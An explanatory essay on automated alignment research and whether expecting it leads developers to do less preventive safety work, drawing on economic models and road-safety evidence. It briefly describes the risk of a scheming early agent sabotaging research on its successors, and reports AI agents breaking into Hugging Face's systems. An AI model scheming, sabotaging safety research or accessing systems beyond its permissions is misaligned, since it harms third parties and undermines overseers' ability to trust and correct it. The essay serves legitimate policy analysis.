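# Whether relying on AI to automate safety research reduces effort on preventive safety measures

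## The plan to have AI do safety research, and what it might displace

In automated safety research, AI systems do most of the research on how to make AI safe, from proposing ideas to running and judging experiments. Most of it deals with alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers intend, even when nobody checks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems, are counting on it to help them with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Neither company currently has another solution. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

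Critics worry that a company or government expecting AI to solve safety problems later may do less about them now, and may end up in more danger than if it had never expected the help.

### How the plan works

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a sequence of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and doubt that the plan is safe, but they base their description on proposals from the plan's supporters.

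The plan begins with Agent 0, which people have checked and believe is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on the alignment of Agent 1, a somewhat stronger system. Together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, and copies of it help study Agent 2. In each later round, Agent N helps supply the evidence for estimating P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

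This can only work if Agent 0 is aligned, since a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on every later agent. The steps between agents also have to be small enough that each agent can align the next.

In early rounds, agents write code and run experiments while people choose the targets and interpret the results. In later rounds, agents propose whole lines of research and assemble much of the safety argument themselves, and people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in checking the work. A developer whose agents outperform the best human researchers could still keep people in charge of checking the agents.

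### From 2022 to the "research intern"

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the plan in roughly this form in 2022. He called the goal a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. He thought people might never solve alignment once and for all, and might not have to. They would need a system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research, and that system could help with the rest. It would be useful even if most of its ideas were poor, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

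Leike also conceded that an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research, the work that makes systems more powerful, because much alignment research looks like it day to day. He answered that developers would automate capability research in any case.

In July 2023 OpenAI made the idea company policy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, and to deliberately train some models to misbehave to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI disbanded the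 team in May 2024, with the compute pledge in dispute, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

Leike has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people need only build "a model that's as good as us at alignment research" and that they have reason to trust with it, rather than align superintelligence directly. He thinks such a model is in sight, noting that over 2025 Anthropic's model Claude took over almost all the writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts. He also acknowledges that his colleagues made little progress on hard tasks with no clear standard of success, and that nobody has solved alignment for models whose actions people can no longer follow.

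Anthropic has since begun to try parts of the plan. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on one well-defined problem, how to train a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. The nine copies recovered 97% of it after five more days. Anthropic chose the problem because it has one objective score, and said that the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. The best-performing method produced no statistically significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production model.

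An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to the step from Agent N to Agent N+1. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its usual training. Anthropic wrote that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. The full study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its conclusion to well-characterized failures, which public benchmarks can already measure, so it does not cover most of the failures that worry people most about superintelligence.

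Google DeepMind is more reserved about this plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to notice and fix problems. They write that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work. But building an AI system that does safety research is not the primary aim of their approach, and they call technical work "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half.

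OpenAI has set dates for the plan. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target by its own measurements, and it has kept the March 2028 target. By "research intern" it means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person a few days.

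In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

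OpenAI's 2028 target is for a general AI researcher, which it wants to use on both deep learning and alignment. The company says it pursues the work partly because automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against other AI systems. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," it writes. That may well be true, but OpenAI is presenting as a benefit the same overlap that Leike conceded was a drawback in 2022. OpenAI adds that it cannot assume safety progress will keep pace with capabilities.

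### Why supporters want it

Human researchers are few and slow, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. If AI systems take over capability research while people continue to do the safety research, the systems will improve faster than the understanding of how to make them safe. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for disaster, unless the safety problem turns out to need little work or developers hold back a great deal. He doubts that they will hold back for long, so he wants safety work to speed up as well.

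He also argues that building a weaker aligned system that can do alignment research should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because the superintelligence could do that research too. He expects it to be much easier, though he grants that people dispute this. Some people mock the plan as getting the AI to do our homework, and he replies that one rarely hears the same complaint about using AI for cancer research.

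The case for automating safety research itself gives some support to the critics' worry. Carlsmith writes that successful automation "relieves some of the pressure" on developers to hold back capability research while slow human researchers catch up. This treats automated safety research and restraint as what economists call substitutes, where more of one makes the other less valuable. But he also treats them as complements, where more of one makes the other more valuable, because automated researchers still need time to do their work and a frantic effort in the middle of a capabilities explosion would be extremely dangerous. Both can be true at once, but someone who hears only the first argument will conclude that slowing down matters less than it did.

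### What the help might displace

Preventive measures are steps that lower risk before a dangerous system exists or before anyone uses it. Three kinds matter here.

Slowing development means pausing training, delaying releases or limiting how fast a developer scales up its models. In the summer of 2026, for instance, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

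Binding oversight means rules and inspections that a developer cannot waive. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for today's voluntary company policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. These rules would also bind OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist.

Human safety researchers are now working on problems that stronger AI systems will raise, before those systems arrive. One of these problems is how to make automated research trustworthy. The trade between human and machine labour is easiest to see in this work. In an informal poll that Leike reports, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Nobody was proposing such a cut, and the answer may only show how useful the tools are, but it gives a rough estimate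 of how much human labour the managers would trade for them.

### Moral hazard and its neighbours

The usual name for the critics' worry is moral hazard. The phrase often covers several different things, and they call for different evidence.

Moral hazard, in the strict sense, means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver who has bought the full damage waiver on a rental car may squeeze it into a parking space he would never try with his own.

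Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has lowered the danger, regardless of who would bear the loss. For example, a cook puts on a cut-resistant glove and slices faster, even though the cook would still be the one injured.

Mitigation deterrence, a term from climate policy, means reducing or delaying prevention because of the prospect of a future remedy. For example, a man hears that a better weight-loss drug will come out in two years and goes on eating as before, although he has no protection yet.

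False assurance occurs when safety work leads people to believe that a system or field is safer than it is. For example, a family might test its smoke alarm, hear the beep and stop worrying, although on many alarms the test button checks the battery and horn but not whether the sensor still detects smoke.

There is true moral hazard in AI development. A catastrophe would hit billions of people who have no share in any AI company's profits, and a company that hurries does not compensate them for the risk. But this moral hazard existed before anyone proposed automated safety research, and the proposal does not shift the loss from one party to another. A laboratory director who wrongly expects AI to solve alignment is no better protected from the loss than before. If she has relaxed because she expects AI to solve the problem in 2028, that is mitigation deterrence. If she has relaxed because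 automated tools already make her models somewhat safer, that is risk compensation. If she has accepted a convincing safety argument from automated research, and nobody caught an error in it, she has not knowingly relaxed. Bowkis and colleagues fear this last case and think it could happen even if none of the agents is scheming.

Whether the problem is called moral hazard also affects how one would address it. Making companies liable for the harm they cause counters moral hazard because whoever takes the risk then bears the loss. Liability would probably have much less effect on a director who already stands to lose everything and has misjudged how soon the remedy will arrive.

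Carlsmith gives the objections plainer names. "Complacency" is the fear that talk of passing the problem to AI will hide how much work people still have to do, and he accepts it as a real concern. "Distraction" is the fear that the plan draws attention and resources away from restraint. He answers that the plan is not a distraction because it deserves a substantial share of the effort. That shows at most that the effort is well spent, and it could still leave less for restraint. "Cover" is the fear that companies will use the plan as an excuse for dangerous work, and he thinks this could happen. If a company would have raced ahead anyway, the excuse does not change its behaviour and can do harm only through its effect on others, such as a regulator who accepts it and holds off.

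### The claim as a chain

Put together, the worry is a chain of four claims:

1. People with influence over AI development expect AI to do much of the safety research in time.

2. Because of this, they judge the danger to be lower, or they think it costs less to wait.

3. They therefore do less prevention than they would otherwise have done.

4. Total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the expectation.

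The expectation that AI will do safety research is easy to document, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much less clear whether it makes people judge the danger to be lower. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, remarked that the announcement and the warning appeared together. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neither statement suggests that the plan has made these researchers complacent. But Pachocki also thinks it unlikely that researchers will soon understand how AI systems carry what they learned in training over to new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful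 AI", and that belief is a reason to keep building more powerful AI.

The claim that the plan reduces prevention depends on what would have happened without it. A company might double its safety staff when, without the plan, it would have tripled it. If a government was never going to pass a binding law, the plan isn't the reason it has none. Pachocki's call for a slowdown therefore does not refute the claim, since he might have called for a longer or earlier one if he had expected no help from AI. A company's failure to slow down does not confirm the claim either, because competition alone might explain it.

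Even the amount of prevention can be hard to judge. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra, its strongest model, and over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed, although the Astra figures alone would have suggested a sharp slowdown.

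Even if expecting help from AI leads people to do less prevention, the overall risk may not rise. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe without AI help is 10% with strong prevention and 16% with weak prevention. People expect help, so they let prevention weaken. If the help arrives and halves the risk, they face 8%, which is lower than the original 10%. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, they face 12% and would have been safer not expecting help. If it never arrives, they face 16%. The help has to cut the risk by 37.5% to make up for the weaker prevention.

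All this assumes that the help comes only because people counted on it and built it. If it would have come anyway and halved the risk, then strong prevention plus the help would have brought the risk down to 5%. The people at 8% would then face a risk three percentage points higher because they relaxed prevention.

No one knows how much more strong prevention would reduce risk than weak prevention, but some researchers think the difference is large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, automated research would have to be very good to make up for people trying less.

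## How lower danger can lead to more risk-taking

People who have one kind of protection often buy less of another, and economists have worked out when. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two things a person can do about a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. In an old house, new wiring is self-protection against fire, and sprinklers are self-insurance.

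### Substitutes and complements

Fire insurance and sprinklers are substitutes. Both cost a building owner money and benefit her only if there is a fire, so a generous insurance policy gives her less reason to pay for sprinklers.

Insurance and new wiring can be substitutes or complements, depending on whether the insurer can see the wiring. If it can't, careful and careless owners pay the same premium. This creates moral hazard in the strict sense, because an insured owner gains little from rewiring when the insurer would pay for most of the damage anyway.

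If the insurer can see the wiring, it can charge less for a safer house. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the fair price of cover as π = p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a fire and π is what the owner pays for each dollar she would receive after one, net of the premium. The insurer keeps π with probability 1 − p and pays out a dollar with probability p, so it breaks even when π(1 − p) = p. A dollar of cover costs about 11 cents when the chance of fire is 10%, and about 5 cents if new wiring lowers that chance to 5%. The more cover the owner wants, the more she saves by rewiring, so insurance now encourages protection.

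A technical remedy can change the value of other precautions much as insurance does. Suppose a fire would cost a homeowner 100 and has a 10% chance of happening. Rewiring costs 3 and halves that chance, which saves her 5 on average, so she would do it. But before she rewires, a free fireproof paint becomes available that cuts the chance of fire by 45%, whatever the wiring. Once she has painted, rewiring would save only 2.75 on average, less than its cost, so she leaves the old wires in. Her chance of a fire is now 5.5%, compared with 5% if the paint had not been available.

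Her choice makes sense, because she now loses 5.5 in all. Without the paint, she would have lost 8, paying 3 for the wiring and losing 5 on average to fire. A new remedy can't leave someone worse off if she bears the whole loss and knows the true odds, since she could always keep her old precautions.

A safety measure that works only alongside another precaution gives people a reason to take that precaution. Carlsmith expects automated researchers to need time to do their work, and if he is right, developers have a reason to slow down.

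### The dangerous valley

The owner's neighbours may object to her choice if their houses would burn too. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a similar problem in AI. They call alignment research extremely valuable and want governments and foundations to support it. But they warn that this research can make a catastrophe more likely by making a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everyone else. They call this range of risk the "dangerous valley".

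A self-interested developer releases a system if

p × L < G,

where p is the probability of disaster, L is what the developer would lose in one, and G is what it gains from the release. The same test tells whether the release is good for society, but with society's loss and gain in place of the developer's. Society's loss is far larger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 50 in a disaster. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will release the system if the risk of disaster is below 20% (10/50), but society benefits only if it is below 2% (20/1,000). The valley is the range between 2% and 20%, where the developer releases the system even though society's expected loss exceeds its gain.

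Suppose the risk is 30% at first. The developer's expected loss is 15, more than its gain of 10, so it doesn't release the system. Then a new alignment technique cuts the risk to 10%. The developer's expected loss falls to 5 and it releases the system, which exposes society to an expected loss of 100 for a gain of 20. If the technique had cut the risk to 1%, the developer's expected loss would have been 0.5 and society's 10, both smaller than their gains.

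In this example, society becomes worse off by about 180 as soon as the risk drops below 20%, because the developer then decides to go ahead. Further safety work reduces that loss. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5%, for instance, lowers society's net loss from 80 to 30. But the risk has to fall below 2%, a fifteenth of its starting level, before society is better off than it was when the developer held back.

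Guest and colleagues point out that alignment work also makes systems more useful. This can widen the valley. A developer has a commercial reason not to release a model that ignores instructions, because it would sell badly. If the technique that cuts the risk to 10% also raises the developer's gain from 10 to 15, the developer will accept any risk below 30%.

The valley can also appear before release, because a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous during training. A developer therefore faces the same choice when deciding whether to start or continue a training run. A regulator faces it too when deciding whether to intervene, and may decide not to if the system looks safer.

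### When the remedy is only expected

In the example so far, the technique works and the developer knows how well. Critics of automated safety research worry more about developers relying on help that has not arrived. Suppose the developer believes that a technique will reduce the risk to 10%, but the risk stays at 30%. The developer goes ahead, expecting a net gain of 5. At 30%, its expected loss is 15, which leaves the developer with a net loss of 5 and society with a net loss of 280.

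| Case | Risk the developer believes | Actual risk | Developer's choice | Net result for developer | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 30% | 30% | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Technique works partly | 10% | 10% | Releases | +5 | −80 |
| Technique works very well | 1% | 1% | Releases | +9.5 | +10 |
| Technique expected, but fails | 10% | 30% | Releases | −5 | −280 |

The developer doesn't need to be certain that the technique works before going ahead. If it thinks the technique has a probability q of working, the risk it expects is 10% × q + 30% × (1 − q). This is below 20% whenever q is above one half, so the developer would go ahead if it thought the technique even slightly more likely to work than to fail.

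Expecting a safety technique to work would lead a developer to take more risk only if it had to decide before finding out whether the technique works. A developer that can wait for the result will release the system if the technique works and hold back if it doesn't. Expectation alone therefore does harm through steps that are hard to undo, such as training a dangerous model or publishing its weights (the numbers anyone would need to run a copy).

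Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to reverse a release. They can do this by running the model on their own computers and letting customers use it over the internet. Being able to reverse a release helps if trouble shows up gradually, but not if the first sign of trouble is a disaster.

In describing the valley, they assume the developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk, but they add that a developer could also enter the valley without realizing it. They treat safety work that creates false confidence as a separate problem.

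### Adding rivals

A developer loses little by waiting a year if it has no rivals, but it may lose the market if it does. Competition then distorts its decision about whether to wait, even before safety technology changes that decision.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random and lies between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

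A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

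s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk is zero.

Knowing more about rivals can increase risk. If two teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

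Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety technology, but adding it takes only one more number. (What follows is an extension of their model and does not appear in their paper.) Suppose a technology multiplies the chance of disaster by k at every level of precaution, so that the chance becomes k(1 − s). The same calculation now gives s = μ/(en) − (1 − k)/k, and the overall risk is

1 − kμ/(en).

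As long as the teams still take some precautions, better safety technology raises the overall risk, because they cut precautions by more than enough to offset the improvement. They cut this much for two reasons. Cutting precautions now adds less danger than it did, and winning is worth more because the winner's AI is more likely to work. Once the teams have dropped all their precautions, further improvements in the technology lower the risk one for one.

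| How much the technology cuts the danger at a given level of precaution | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No technology | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

In a race between two teams, which starts out safer than a race between five, a technology that removes a fifth of the danger makes a disaster more likely, and one that removes half leaves the risk unchanged. With five teams, removing half the danger lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%, because the teams were already taking few precautions.

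The model is crude because precautions in it only slow teams down, although some real precautions also improve the product, and because each team decides only once. But a much more detailed model gives a similar pattern.

### A model with safety technology built in

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states racing to use a new technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hit both states. A state that waits may learn more, and a state that learns enough can deploy the technology with no danger. Losing the race harms a state, but less than a disaster does.

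In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low (losing is 30% as bad as a disaster), one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. What the states do depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

- Above about 20%, both states wait while one is ahead. If the other catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version they have.
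- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have from the start.

Reducing the danger from just above 20% to just below 17% makes each use of the powerful version safer but a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions do lower the overall risk, because by then neither state can become any less careful. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues give the states the benefit of the doubt and report the one with the lowest risk.

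When enmity is higher, the states are willing to deploy the powerful version even if it is quite dangerous. Because they are already less cautious, safety improvements reduce their caution less and start to help sooner. Higher enmity never makes the race safer, but it makes safety technology more likely to reduce the risk.

The draft uses fully autonomous weapons as its practical example. Major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments to field them while much of the danger remains. The draft suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they have made a weapon much safer, or try to make a less powerful weapon safer so that states choose it instead.

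A state that is behind can also be more reckless than one that has caught up, when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among human participants, who were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind and also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment didn't test what happens when the unsafe option becomes safer, so it supports the models' assumptions about competition but doesn't show that safety technology makes people take more risk.

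*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms rush when being first pays well, but that they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' mistakes.

### How much of the gain can speed cancel?

The offset is the amount of safety that people lose by taking more risk. With no offset, a safety measure lowers the risk by as much as it would if nobody changed their behaviour, while a full offset returns the risk to where it started. Researchers have tried to measure the offset in traffic, where drivers may respond to safer cars by driving faster.

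In AI development, one way to take more risk is to move faster. As an invented example, suppose that each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a developer builds five generations a year. The risk is about 9.6% a year. Automated safety research then halves the danger of each generation to 1%:

| Generations built per year | Risk per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | None |
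| 7 | 6.8% | About 40% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Full |
| 15 | 14.0% | More than full |

If a technique halves the danger of each step, developers would have to take twice as many steps to cancel the gain. If it removes nine-tenths of the danger, they would have to take ten times as many, which would be difficult even for a company in a hurry. Extra risk-taking is therefore more likely to cancel much of a modest improvement than much of a huge one.

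But counting the risk per year can mislead. If it takes 20 generations to reach superintelligence, halving the danger of each one cuts the total risk from about 33% to 18%, no matter how fast the developer gets there. Speed still matters because it leaves less time to learn between generations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this learning in a model of companies racing each other.

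Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the kind of progress in safety matters too. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of the safety research. If either does, both face a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that one hasn't happened yet.

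The firms can "race", which means going at full speed, or "pace", which means staying level with the safety research. Which of these is stable depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same however far ahead the firms get, and the cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Here α is how quickly a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves, and β is how quickly they shrink as its rival's AI improves. Below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with the safety research can't keep to its pace, because either firm would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, only keeping pace is stable. Between the cutoffs, the firms could settle into either racing or keeping pace.

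Suppose that α is 2 and β is 1 per year and that safety research moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of about 4.2% and 8.3% a month. At a hazard of 10% a month, the firms pace and face no danger. If a safety technique makes it less dangerous to get ahead and lowers the hazard to 3% a month, the firms race instead. A catastrophe is then certain if they continue long enough, so the increase in risk-taking more than offsets the technique's benefit.

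But if automated research also speeds up safety research to 80% of full speed, firms lose less by waiting for it, and the cutoffs drop to about 1.7% and 3.3% a month. At a hazard of 3%, pacing is possible again, although the firms could still end up racing. Automated safety research would probably both make reckless development less dangerous and shorten the wait for a safe path, and its net effect on risk-taking depends on which of these is larger.

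In theory, the offset can also be only partial. The 2026 paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* looks at companies that build products on a shared AI model. These companies spend less on safety when the model's provider spends more, but total spending on safety does not fall. Each company could still lose its own customers, so it doesn't cut back by the full amount.

### Can liability or licensing remove the valley?

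The valley exists because the developer doesn't bear most of the harm. Liability is one of several ways to change that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety, but doesn't model it. The numbers from the valley example give an idea of what removing the valley would require.

If the developer had to pay for society's entire loss of 1,000, it would release the system only if the risk were below 1% (10/1,000). It would hold back at 10%, and would still do so if it mistook a 30% risk for a 10% one, so full liability protects against fairly large mistakes. Full liability would be slightly too strict, because the developer receives only half of the benefits and would refuse a release at 1.5% that society would gain from.

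The money would be hard to collect. If everything the developer owns is worth 50, a court can't take 1,000 from it, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts. A law could require the developer to buy insurance before release, with a premium that depends on the risk, as in the house with the visible wiring. At a 10% risk, a fair premium for the 950 of harm that falls on others would be 95, far more than the developer's gain. But the insurer would have to be able to judge the risk and pay the claim, and probably no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

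Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which does not depend on collecting payment afterwards. A government that cared about society's losses would refuse a licence if the risk exceeded 2%. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above some very high level. In the example, the clause would have to cut the developer's gain from 10 to 1 to lower the highest risk it would accept from 20% to society's 2%. They add that limiting who can build or steal the most powerful systems would help, since one reckless developer is enough to put everyone in the valley.

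A partial safety improvement, such as a technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, does no harm if a licensing body knows the true risk and can refuse release, because the system stays unreleased until it is safe enough. But if the body believes the risk is 1% when it is really 30%, it will approve the release, and society will lose as much as it would have without licensing. Critics can also worry that governments may see less need for licensing and liability, which are themselves preventive measures, if they expect AI to solve the safety problem.

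### Developers who would race anyway

A safety technique can't weaken a developer's restraint if the developer would release the system without it. Suppose a rival's presence raises the value of release to the developer from 10 to 20. The developer will now accept any risk below 40%, so it releases at 30% without waiting for a better technique, leaving society 280 worse off. A technique that cuts the risk to 10% reduces that loss to 80, an improvement of 200. If the developer would otherwise have waited, the same technique makes society 80 worse off.

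There is reason to think that some developers are in this position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. But developers have also shown some restraint, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks. It might have chosen a shorter pause if the system had looked safer.

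Someone who doesn't know which kind of developer they are dealing with can weigh the two cases by how likely each is. In the example, the technique does more good than harm on average if the chance that the developer would otherwise have held back is below about 71%. At that point, the expected harm (71% of 80) roughly equals the expected benefit (29% of 200).

There is no such trade-off when people expect a safety technique and it then fails. If the developer would have held back without that expectation, society goes from 0 to −280. If the developer would have raced anyway, society is at −280 either way. So the argument that developers would race regardless is a good defence of safety techniques that work, but for techniques that don't arrive in time, it implies at most that expecting them did no extra harm.

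## Evidence from road safety, flood protection and medicine

Theory alone can't tell how large the offset usually is. Researchers have been measuring it longest on the roads.

The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society gives the example of a guardrail that engineers expect to cut drivers' deaths by 10%. If deaths fall by only 7% and nothing else has changed, changes in drivers' behavior have offset 30% of the expected gain.

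### Peltzman and the car-safety rules

In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether these rules had saved lives. He had data from 1947 to 1972, and used the years before the rules to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then projected the death rate for the years after the rules began and compared it with the actual rate.

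Peltzman was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His explanation was that drivers like to go fast, and a safer car lets them do so at less risk to themselves. People outside the car then face faster traffic without the car's protection. The review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that crashes causing only property damage had become more common.

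Peltzman also made a weaker claim in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published the same year, where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Drivers could well have taken somewhat more risk without cancelling the whole benefit, and later research mostly supports this weaker claim.

His method makes the stronger claim unreliable, because if anything missing from his model pushed deaths up after 1965, the projection would be too low and the rules would look useless. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added the weight of cars, the share of trucks in traffic and the types of road driven on. They still found signs that drivers' extra safety led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

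Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared vehicles instead of projecting national trends. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for vehicle type and age. Vehicles that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's explanation implies they should have had more.

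### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws are a cleaner test because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belts make drivers careless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should rise with belt use.

Vrolix summarises several early studies that found this pattern. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin examined its monthly casualty figures from 1969 to 1984. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23% after the law, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin warned that something other than the law might explain the rise. Evans and Graham compared American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat-belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. In states with "secondary" enforcement, where police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3%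 among cyclists.

Even if belts caused all of that rise, it offset only part of the lives saved. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died on American roads each year. At those numbers, an 8% fall in deaths inside cars saves 2,800 lives, while a 10% rise in deaths outside them adds 500 deaths, which offsets 18% of the gain.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, doubted that belts had caused the rise. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can be correlated even if belts don't change how anyone drives. Cohen and Einav had data on belt use in all 50 states and Washington, DC, between 1983 and 1997. When they compared states with one another, 1% more belt use was associated with 0.16% more deaths outside cars, much as earlier researchers had found.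 When they compared each state with itself over time, more belt use was associated with fewer deaths outside cars.

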